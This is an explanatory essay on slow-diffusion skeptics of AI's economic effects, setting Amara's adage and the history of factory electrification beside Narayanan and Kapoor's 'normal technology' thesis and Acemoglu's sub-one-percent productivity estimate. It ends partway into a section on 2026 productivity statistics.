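# Slow-diffusion skeptics on AI: Narayanan and Kapoor, Acemoglu and others

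## What would it mean for Amara's adage to be right about AI?

Slow-diffusion skeptics expect artificial intelligence to change the economy much more slowly than the companies building it predict. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in work and organisation that make it profitable. The best-known skeptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who expect diffusion to take decades, and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than one percent to total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and is economists' usual measure of what technology adds.

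In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) places Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu among "the patient", who expect AI to bring gradual change over several decades. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, and the "excited" expect it to create more opportunities for workers than it destroys. The label "patient" describes only the pace of change, and Tawil notes that the patient disagree among themselves about how large the change will eventually be.

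Amara's adage, an old saying among technologists, is that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little of it in the long run. The skeptics plainly agree with the first half, but it is much less obvious that they agree with the second.

### Roy Amara and the saying

Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an American engineer and forecaster. According to Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague, he joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1952. In 1970 he became president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit that helps companies and governments think about the long term.

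Colleagues agree that the saying is Amara's, but its date and wording are less certain. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates it to 1978. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, quotes the forecaster Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo believed that the saying first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s, but could not identify one. Richard Dalton, also of the Institute, credited Amara in a 2001 email that Atkins (2001) passed on in *Amara's law*, but admitted that people there disagreed about the exact words. Other people called it a "law", which made Amara uncomfortable. Saffo recalled that Amara considered it an observation, a rule of thumb.

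The idea is at least as old as Amara's version and may be older. In 1965 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider called it a "modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. Bill Gates published a variant about two years and ten years, which WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, traces to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*. Saffo knew of vaguer forms from the early 1900s and credited Amara with putting the point crisply and tying it to business forecasting.

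These versions differ on how long the long run is. For Licklider and Gates, it has begun by year ten. Ridley thinks people underestimate a technology's effects at twenty years and guesses that they get them about right at fifteen. In the debate over AI, the near term ends at roughly ten years. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, and the patient camp in Tawil's paper expects no collapse in the demand for labour within ten to fifteen. So the long run has to mean several decades here if the adage is to apply to the same periods as the skeptics' claims.

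### Effects compared with expectations

The adage compares what a technology does with what people thought it would do. This is easy to miss. A huge long-run effect that everybody saw coming would be a counterexample to the long-run half, just as a disappointing one would be. To find out whether a writer accepts the whole adage about AI, one has to ask three things:

1. Are near-term expectations too high?
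2. Will the long-run effect be large?
3. Will it be larger than people now expect?

In *Amara's Law*, a column written for *IEEE Micro* and available on Digitopoly, the economist Shane Greenstein explains each half of the adage separately. He argues that early forecasts run too high because technologists overlook friction from procurement, training, incompatible systems and staff with settled routines. One of his examples is VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists warmed to it because they could show its coloured overlays to patients who were reluctant to have a filling, which the company learned only by watching dentists at work. Later forecasts, Greenstein argues, run too low because thousands of such adjustments accumulate and nobody can foresee their combined effect.

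Greenstein traces both errors to a habit of looking at the technology and ignoring the economy around it. But a skeptic may believe that friction slows a technology's effects without believing that those effects accumulate. A skeptic may also think near-term hopes are too high because the technology is less capable than its makers claim. Neither position implies a large effect later.

It is also hard to compare AI's effect with what people expect, because their expectations differ so much. Tawil quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and the economist Anton Korinek as raising the possibility that labour becomes "optional for the economy". AI could have as large an effect as electricity and still fall short of hopes or fears of that size, in which case the long-run half of the adage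 would be false.

Most people expect far less. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups for forecasts about the American economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, the respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group, including AI company staff, expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Typical baseline forecasts from government agencies and the private sector were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. So "the AI laboratories' expectations" could mean their leaders' public statements or the much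 lower median forecast of their employees, and the long-run half of the adage could be right about one and wrong about the other.

"Large" is also ambiguous. A technology has a level effect if it makes the economy richer once, after which growth returns to its old rate. It has a growth effect if it makes the economy grow faster permanently. The difference is hard to see over a decade but enormous over a century. A technology can also transform how people organise work without having much of either effect.

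The internet's long-run effect may reasonably be called large or modest, depending on whether one looks at how industries are organised or at productivity. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet's economic impact would prove "no greater than the fax machine's", a remark Ridley uses to show how people underestimate a technology once the first excitement has passed. Judged by the organisation of industries, the prediction was badly wrong. Greenstein describes how digital music, after years of lawsuits and falling revenue, changed the way people produce, distribute, discover and pay for recordings. But in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) describes the productivity boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s as fading disappointingly early, after perhaps ten years.

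### Electricity in the factory

The standard example of a slow but large effect is the electrification of American factories. Until the late nineteenth century, most factories had one central steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire plant.

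Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates the first use of electric motors in manufacturing to about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. In some textile mills, a single large motor drove well over a thousand looms through the old shafts and belts. Group drive came next, with several motors that each turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines. Unit drive came last, with a motor on every machine and no shafts. This let managers arrange machines in the order in which work moved through the plant. Devine attributes most of electricity's value to this freedom, since the direct energy savings were small by comparison.

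The spread took more than four decades. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, an earlier memorandum, gives the share of factory drive capacity that came from electric motors:

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Productivity lagged even further behind. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. In 1909, electric motors already supplied a quarter of factory power, but an economist assessing them then would have found little gain in productivity.

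David and Wright attribute much of the delay in electrifying factories to old plants that still worked. Scrapping a serviceable steam-powered factory did not pay, and adding motors to its existing equipment captured only part of the benefit. Electricity from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914–1917. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could build on a single storey and lay out around unit drive. The gains were broad, with productivity growth speeding up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

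Electricity was not the only cause of that surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then passed laws that kept it from resuming. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to the general price level than a decade earlier, and firms became choosier about whom they hired and kept. David and Wright attribute the boom to the combination of two largely independent developments, one in technology and one in the labour market. The 5% figure therefore does not measure the eventual gain from a new technology alone.

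Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. David and Wright repeat four criteria from other economists: wide scope for improvement, a broad range of uses, a place in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies. They also worry that people have proposed more examples than history could plausibly contain. If AI is a general-purpose technology, electrification is a reason to expect a delay, but it is weaker evidence about how large the eventual effects will be. Krugman thinks electrification is a good precedent for AI but would give equal weight to two other episodes, the fading of the information technology boom and the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies.

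Electrification is also incomplete evidence for the adage. It shows that a slow effect can be large, but not that people at the time underestimated it. Devine, David and Wright measured motors and output, not what people in the 1880s expected. The short-run half of the adage looks right. Tim Harford, in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, writes that electricity's potential seemed clear at the start, and yet motors supplied less than 5% of factory drive by 1900. There is less evidence for the long-run half. As early as 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding was urging manufacturers to carry power around their plants by wire and to give each group of machines its own motor, so at least one person had foreseen part of the change.

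### An invented example

The arithmetic of slow diffusion is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Imagine a technology that will finally raise output by 20%. It spreads along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of places to go. Let the midpoint fall at year 25 and the steepness be 0.2 a year. The percentage gain in output after $t$ years is then

$$G(t) = \frac{20}{1 + e^{-0.2(t-25)}}$$

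At year 10 the exponent is 3, $e^{3}$ is about 20.1, and the gain is 20 divided by 21.1, or about 0.95%. The gain reaches 10% at year 25 and 19% at year 40. During the first decade the technology adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, which would be very hard to detect in national statistics. Around year 25 it adds about one point a year. Only one more point remains after year 40, so this is a level effect, although an economist living through the middle years could easily mistake it for a growth effect. At year 10 the technology has delivered about 5% of its final gain, which matches electricity's 5% share of factory drive in 1899.

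Whether the adage holds for this technology depends on what people expected at the start, which the curve does not show. If they expected a gain of 5% after ten years and 10% in the end, both halves of the adage are right. If they expected 5% after ten years and 40% in the end, only the short-run half is right. The survey medians give a more realistic comparison. Growth of 2.5% a year instead of 2.0% for forty years leaves output a little over a fifth higher. If AI accounted for all of that difference, the median respondent would have slightly overestimated a technology that raised output by 19%.

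A second hypothetical technology spreads fast, with its midpoint at year 5 and a steepness of 0.6, but will never add more than 1% to output. Its gain at year 10 is 0.95%, the same as the first technology's, yet by year 40 the first has added nineteen times as much as the second. A small ten-year gain therefore does not show that the long-run effect is small. A skeptic who claims the long-run effect is small needs a separate argument about how much of it is still to come after year 10.

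## Why do Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, and how large a change do they foresee?

Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet in their best-known essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call those technologies "normal" too, so the word does not imply that AI's long-run effect will be small. It means that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it, and that it will spread over decades, as earlier tools did. They oppose the view that AI is a coming superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human abilities and acts largely on its own.

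Kapoor and Narayanan have kept developing the argument in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology* (2026). It also covers AI's dangers, but those arguments are separate from the economic ones because an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion comes last, and may require new company structures, laws and norms. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example and the main speed limits for each stage, though he calls the last two "early adoption" and "adaptation":

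| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | The last mile of product development; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Learning curves; safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

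Products lag behind methods partly because an AI system that can do a task may not do it reliably. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision, gets each step right 99% of the time. It will finish a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. That may be good enough for a first draft of a report but useless for paying invoices. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called this gap between capability and reliability a major barrier to useful agents. They have since coauthored a paper that, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy.

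Developers often cannot close the gap without real use, which expands slowly when mistakes could do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, because better software could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But this process took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. In offices, much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down. AI developers may have to learn it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm, while privacy rules restrict what they can carry from one to the next.

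This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. The legal tasks that would matter most if AI took them over, such as preparing a filing, are the hardest to test because they have no single correct answer.

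Safety concerns slow adoption most where errors hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical models that were decades old. The health software company Epic built a more complex tool to predict sepsis, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point a prediction was too late to be useful. This is good evidence that caution can hold back new methods for decades in high-stakes decisions, but much weaker evidence about office work, where a mistake usually wastes an hour of someone's time.

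Even for low-stakes work, people need time to change their habits and learn where a tool goes wrong. Organisations need longer, as the owners of steam-powered factories did when they switched to electricity. Some institutions barely change. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

### Why slow impact does not require slow progress

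Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Readers often mistake their view for a prediction that AI research will stall. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and many people found it disappointing, and Narayanan and Kapoor used the guide to tell these new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood it. Neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is therefore evidence for or against their view.

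Narayanan and Kapoor also think invention has limits. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades before building the whole field on them, and may now be neglecting alternatives to the current approach in the same way. But the forecast of decades would stand without these limits, because it rests on the stages after invention and on an economic effect of automation. Once machines do a task cheaply, its price falls and people move to work that machines do not yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not expect a vast part of the economy to be automated all at once.

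The obvious challenge is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one. The blogger Scott Alexander, a coauthor of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to the essay at length. He treated this as a central point of disagreement and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it. *Lab vs. Life* summarises *AI 2027* as a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a research lab. If that is possible, AI developers do not need the slow feedback from real use that Narayanan and Kapoor consider essential.

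They answered that a better technical design cannot remove the bottlenecks, because these lie outside the AI system. This is convincing for drug trials and legislation, since even an AI system that redesigned itself overnight would have to wait for patients' results and for a legislature to vote. It is less convincing for reliability, which is a property of the AI system itself. A more capable system might also learn a firm's unwritten knowledge faster, or need less skill from its users. So rapid self-improvement could plausibly loosen the limits on innovation and adoption without speeding up law and institutions. How much of the economy would then change quickly depends on how much of it those institutions govern, which Narayanan and Kapoor have not quantified.

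Their position on self-improvement has also shifted somewhat. In the 2025 guide they applied their thesis even to AI that improves itself, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. In July 2026 the condition appeared in the outline of a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, which Narayanan (2026) gave at a machine learning conference in Seoul. He said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He said researchers should take the possibility seriously, but that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

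The condition is reasonable, but it limits what the argument can show. Much of the disagreement between Alexander and Narayanan is about whether a discontinuity is coming, and a framework that holds only if there is none cannot be evidence that there will be none.

### Deployment and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that AI is spreading slowly comes mostly from 2024 and 2025. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Because most of them used it rarely, this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours, and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These estimates imply that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. At that rate, using AI in every working hour would bring a one-time gain of 25% in output per hour. A much larger gain would need better AI, reorganised work,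 or both.

The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer. The PC reached 20% of adults within three years of its first mass-market release, while generative AI reached 40% within two. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive while a chatbot is nearly free, and that the comparison leaves out hours of use. Measured differently, they say, AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC.

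Their slogan for this is "deployment is not diffusion". A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long, and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently only doubled that number. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but many of those uses were routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

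"Thinking" models work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor note that use rose dramatically after the release of GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think at length. They reasonably take this as a sign that products matter more than models, but it also shows that a single design change can remove a learning curve almost immediately.

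All these figures describe the first few years of generative AI, so they are a poor guide to how much people use it in late 2026. The newer evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well.

Revenue is harder to dismiss than user counts, since customers seldom keep paying for something they do not use. The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it was a year earlier. That is very fast growth, but $10 billion a quarter, earned worldwide, is still less than 0.2% of the size of the American economy.

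Agents have improved too. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that toy operating systems are common student projects with public code, and that Google had released neither the agents' code nor their logs. They still accepted that there was growing evidence of agents working on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This evidence weakens their 2025 claim about the reliability gap, at least for software, but not their claim about diffusion, because the demonstration did not require any business to change how it operates.

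Employment data is the hardest evidence for them to explain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The distinction between deployment and diffusion does little to explain this, because employment effects come at the end of the four stages. If AI caused the gap, firms changed their behaviour within about four years. One possible explanation is that the four stages describe what a firm must do to get the full benefit of AI, but a firm can hire fewer juniors without reorganising or waiting for a new law, so AI could hurt young workers quickly even if it raises productivity slowly.

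The finding falls short of a refutation, because a gap between more and less exposed jobs can have other causes and the study's title rules out widespread displacement. Narayanan and Kapoor had already acknowledged in 2025 that a few occupations, such as translators and copywriters, had lost many jobs. They also report that the journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects their views on AI's dangers, accepted their labour argument in 2026 because GDP growth was average and unemployment was below 5%.

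### Could "normal" turn out to be wrong?

If a "normal" technology can spread quickly or slowly and have large or small effects, the label has no predictive value. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. In the guide, they describe their thesis as "almost tautological" to many readers and as a very weak claim, because its core is the causal chain from capability to impact, not any particular impact. They say its purpose is to oppose the superintelligence worldview, whose supporters find the opposite claims just as obvious. Others complain that the label is misleading. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the advanced AI the two are willing to imagine would be straight out of science fiction.

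The causal chain may be close to a truism, but the prediction that change will take decades can be tested. If most firms had rebuilt their work around AI by 2032, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong. They also made two narrower predictions that could fail sooner. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple software. The other is that AI will not outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

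Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecasting prediction on the idea that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible, because the events are partly random, and that good teams are already near the limit. Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to equip humans with the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had always meant the ability of humans with tools, and that better tools, including AI, improve human performance too.

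Narayanan and Kapoor stood by the prediction in September 2025, but it is hard to score. They never said how large a lead would count as meaningful, or how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration, the tendency to be more or less confident than one's record justifies. And if the human team may use AI, the contest is no longer between humans and AI. An AI system would refute the prediction if it consistently beat trained teams using ordinary statistical tools by a wide margin, but not if it beat only amateurs or individual experts.

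Such a defeat would weaken their view of superintelligence more than their timetable, because hospitals would still take years to change how they work even if AI could forecast elections very well.

### How large a change?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to being called AI skeptics. They say their view counts as skeptical only in what they call the Silicon Valley bubble, and they think their expectations for labour are at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan described AI as a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

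The change Narayanan and Kapoor foresee is mostly in what people do all day. Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs were manual, and most people today do something their ancestors would not have recognised as work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar shift, in which people spend a growing share of their work telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan sums up the prospect for labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

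The slides also contain a more modest comparison. Narayanan predicts that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does now, though that role would have sounded crazy when the internet was new. He notes that the internet had small effects on productivity, and that over a few decades it decimated some professions but helped people in the vast majority of jobs. The two comparisons are compatible as predictions about the content of work, but they imply very different changes in output. The Industrial Revolution began a lasting rise in growth, while the internet, by Narayanan's account, produced a small gain. He and Kapoor do not say which of the two AI will resemble.

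They are clearer in ruling out superintelligence, which they consider "incoherent as usually conceptualized" because they don't think intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could stand far above humanity. They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what counts, and that people have always gained it through their tools. (Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show is titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*.) They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think that people working with AI will rarely fall far behind AI working alone.

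theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute now turns on this point. If AI can come to do everything a person can do, including managing other AI systems, there will be no work left for people to move to. And theahura sees no task that is safe, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train a model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply has to be that people will keep control because badly controlled AI is too unreliable to be good business, and because the law can require it. That is plausible while AI makes expensive mistakes. It becomes a political hope rather than an economic forecast if AI eventually makes fewer mistakes than its supervisors.

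Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world of advanced but controllable AI and decline to predict anything beyond it: "What comes after it? We do not know." They say that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial economy, but not about computers. When the *AI 2027* group presses them about 2035 or 2045, they answer that such scenarios make sense only within that group's worldview.

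On the first of the three questions that Amara's adage raises, Narayanan and Kapoor clearly think that near-term expectations, at least those of AI company leaders, are too high. On the second, they expect a large long-run effect on the organisation of work, but do not commit to one on GDP. They do not answer the third. They foresee a smaller effect than believers in superintelligence do, but apparently a larger one than most economists do, at least for labour.

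Narayanan and Kapoor do expect AI's social effects to surprise people, because these effects depend on how people use the technology and can't be predicted from its design. Greenstein gives a similar explanation for why later forecasts run too low. But effects can turn out larger or smaller than expected, as two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples show. Few observers foresaw how many people would turn to AI chatbots for companionship. Many predicted that AI would soon be manipulating elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this had not happened by September 2025.

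## How does Acemoglu reach a gain below one percent, and what does it say about the long run?

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu estimates how much AI will add to output, using a simple multiplication. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024) puts the gain in American total factor productivity (TFP) at no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.064% a year. Goldman Sachs had forecast an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year, more than twenty times as much.

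### Tasks and Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu uses a task-based model that he developed in earlier work with the economist Pascual Restrepo. It treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign either to workers or to capital, which includes software, and automation shifts tasks from workers to capital. In this model, AI can raise productivity by automating tasks, making workers better at the tasks they keep, improving work that machines already do, or creating new tasks. His 0.66% estimate includes only the first two.

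Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem to get from single tasks to the whole economy. It holds that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by that saving times the part's share of GDP. If trucking made up 2% of GDP and became 10% cheaper, total productivity would rise by 0.2%. The theorem is exact only for small savings, because it leaves out people's tendency to buy more of what has become cheaper.

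### The calculation

Acemoglu first estimated the share of work that AI could affect. He used estimates by Eloundou and colleagues, made partly with GPT-4's help, of how much of each task AI and the software built on it could do. Weighting occupations by their share of total wages, he found that 20% of American labour tasks are exposed to AI in this sense.

But an AI system that can do a task may still cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that automation with computer vision, software that interprets images, would be cost-effective for only 23% of exposed tasks. Acemoglu applied their figure to all kinds of AI. Multiplying the 20% of tasks exposed to AI by 23% gives 4.6% of tasks that would be cost-effective to automate.

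For the savings on those tasks he averaged two studies from 2023, by Noy and Zhang and by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which gave a 27% reduction in labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the work, so the total saving is 14.4%. The result is

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66%. When Acemoglu added a study with larger savings, which he thought less likely to apply broadly, or allowed for cheaper computer chips, he still got only about 0.9%.

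He then argued that even 0.66% was probably too high. The studies measured easy-to-learn tasks, where anyone can tell whether the result is good. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on context, and an AI system has no objective measure of success to learn from. Acemoglu assumed that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy, and that AI saves a quarter as much on the hard ones. This cuts the average saving to about 80% of the original figure (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) and the gain to 0.53%. He calls these assumptions speculative.

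The GDP figures are higher than the TFP figures because TFP leaves out investment. When technology makes capital more productive, firms buy more of it, and the extra equipment adds to output. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 0.93–1.16% over the decade, or by up to 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation. With the adjustment for hard tasks, the GDP gain is at most 0.90%. He points out that the extra investment does not by itself make people better off, since they consume less to fund it.

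### Which input matters most?

Doubling any input doubles the estimated gain, so the inputs differ only in how far they could plausibly rise and how good the evidence for them is. If firms automated every exposed task, the gain would be 2.9%. If AI eliminated the labour cost of the original 4.6% of tasks, it would be 2.5%. If every task in the economy were exposed but only 23% were worth automating, it would be 3.3%. Acemoglu's figure can therefore reach Goldman Sachs's only if several inputs rise together.

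The 23% figure is the input with the weakest support. It comes from computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a custom system, whereas a general chatbot needs much less setup. In discussing investment, Acemoglu says that generative AI does not seem to require huge spending by its users. The 23% figure should also rise more than the other inputs over time, as AI gets cheaper and firms learn to use it.

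### Other economists, same formula

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. In 2026 Anton Korinek and four coauthors used a similar one for three scenarios that Anthropic published. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, sets out all their assumptions:

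| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that where AI is used | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
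| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

Korinek and his coauthors measure savings in logarithms, which give large savings more weight. The table converts these to ordinary percentages, so multiplying down its columns gives less than the totals shown. Their modest scenario produces a gain close to Acemoglu's estimate, but within six years. The formula causes little of the disagreement, since even in the extreme scenario simple multiplication gives 14.4% and the full model gives 13.4%.

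Other estimates fall between Acemoglu's and the extreme scenario. A group of OECD economists expects AI to add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, according to a summary in Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity* (2025). In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue against the most extreme forecasts but consider GDP growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore near the bottom of the range even among economists who reject explosive growth.

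### Does the estimate assume that AI stops improving?

The economist Tom Cunningham, who compiled many such forecasts in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), objects that they assume no further progress in AI. The objection largely holds for Acemoglu's 27%, which comes from studies of early models, but less so for his 20%, because his exposure data, he notes, allow for expected improvements in the technology.

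Korinek objects to the division between easy and hard tasks, arguing that difficulty is a continuum and that AI will keep getting better at harder tasks. That is plausible, but it would change Acemoglu's estimate little. If AI became as good at the hard exposed tasks as at the easy ones, the estimate would only rise from 0.53% back to 0.66%. Korinek's objection would matter much only if this progress also let AI do work that Acemoglu counted as unexposed, or made many more tasks worth automating.

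Newer data on individual tasks show much larger savings. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compared Acemoglu's inputs with Anthropic's records of how people use its models. Both sources imply that AI affects tasks accounting for 18–20% of wages, which supports Acemoglu's exposure figure over Aghion and Bunel's 60%, at least for AI as people used it in early 2026. But laboratory experiments found that people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage records imply 9 to 12 times as fast. Adhikari attributes the gap between growth estimates of 0.06 and 0.7–1.2 percentage points a year to this difference in speed.

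The speedup can't account for all of that. Working ten times as fast saves 90% of the labour cost, and using 90% instead of 27% raises Acemoglu's ten-year gain to 2.2%. If people bought so much more of the cheaper work that total spending on it stayed the same, the gain would be nearly 6%. The higher estimate implies 7–12%, so it must also differ from Acemoglu's in another way, most likely in how much of the exposed work AI does. Usage records probably overstate the speedup, because people bring AI the tasks it does well and may take time to check the answers.

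*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects the benefits of better models ten years ahead, based on experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1% and a labour share of 57% to get about 20%. But it leaves out Acemoglu's 23%, which in effect assumes that firms will automate every exposed task within the decade. It also uses a productivity gain where the formula needs a cost saving. Acemoglu treats the two as interchangeable, which makes little difference at 27%, but a worker who produces 175% more per hour has cut the labour cost of each unit by 64%. Using 64% and including the 23% gives a gain of about 1.7%.

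Better models could thus plausibly double or triple Acemoglu's estimate, but a larger increase would require faster adoption or a wider range of tasks. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, he still put the gain at roughly 0.55% in June 2026, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated.

Acemoglu defends his position in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished in translation as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He accepts that AI's results in programming and radiology are impressive, but says they come from laboratory settings where the context is clear. This is out of date for programming, since paying customers now use AI to write software. The argument is stronger for jobs that depend on an organisation's unwritten knowledge.

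### Productivity statistics through 2026

In the same essay, Acemoglu applies to AI the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that you could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He adds that the gains are missing "at least for now" and refers to several studies that found no significant rise in productivity at firms that had adopted AI.

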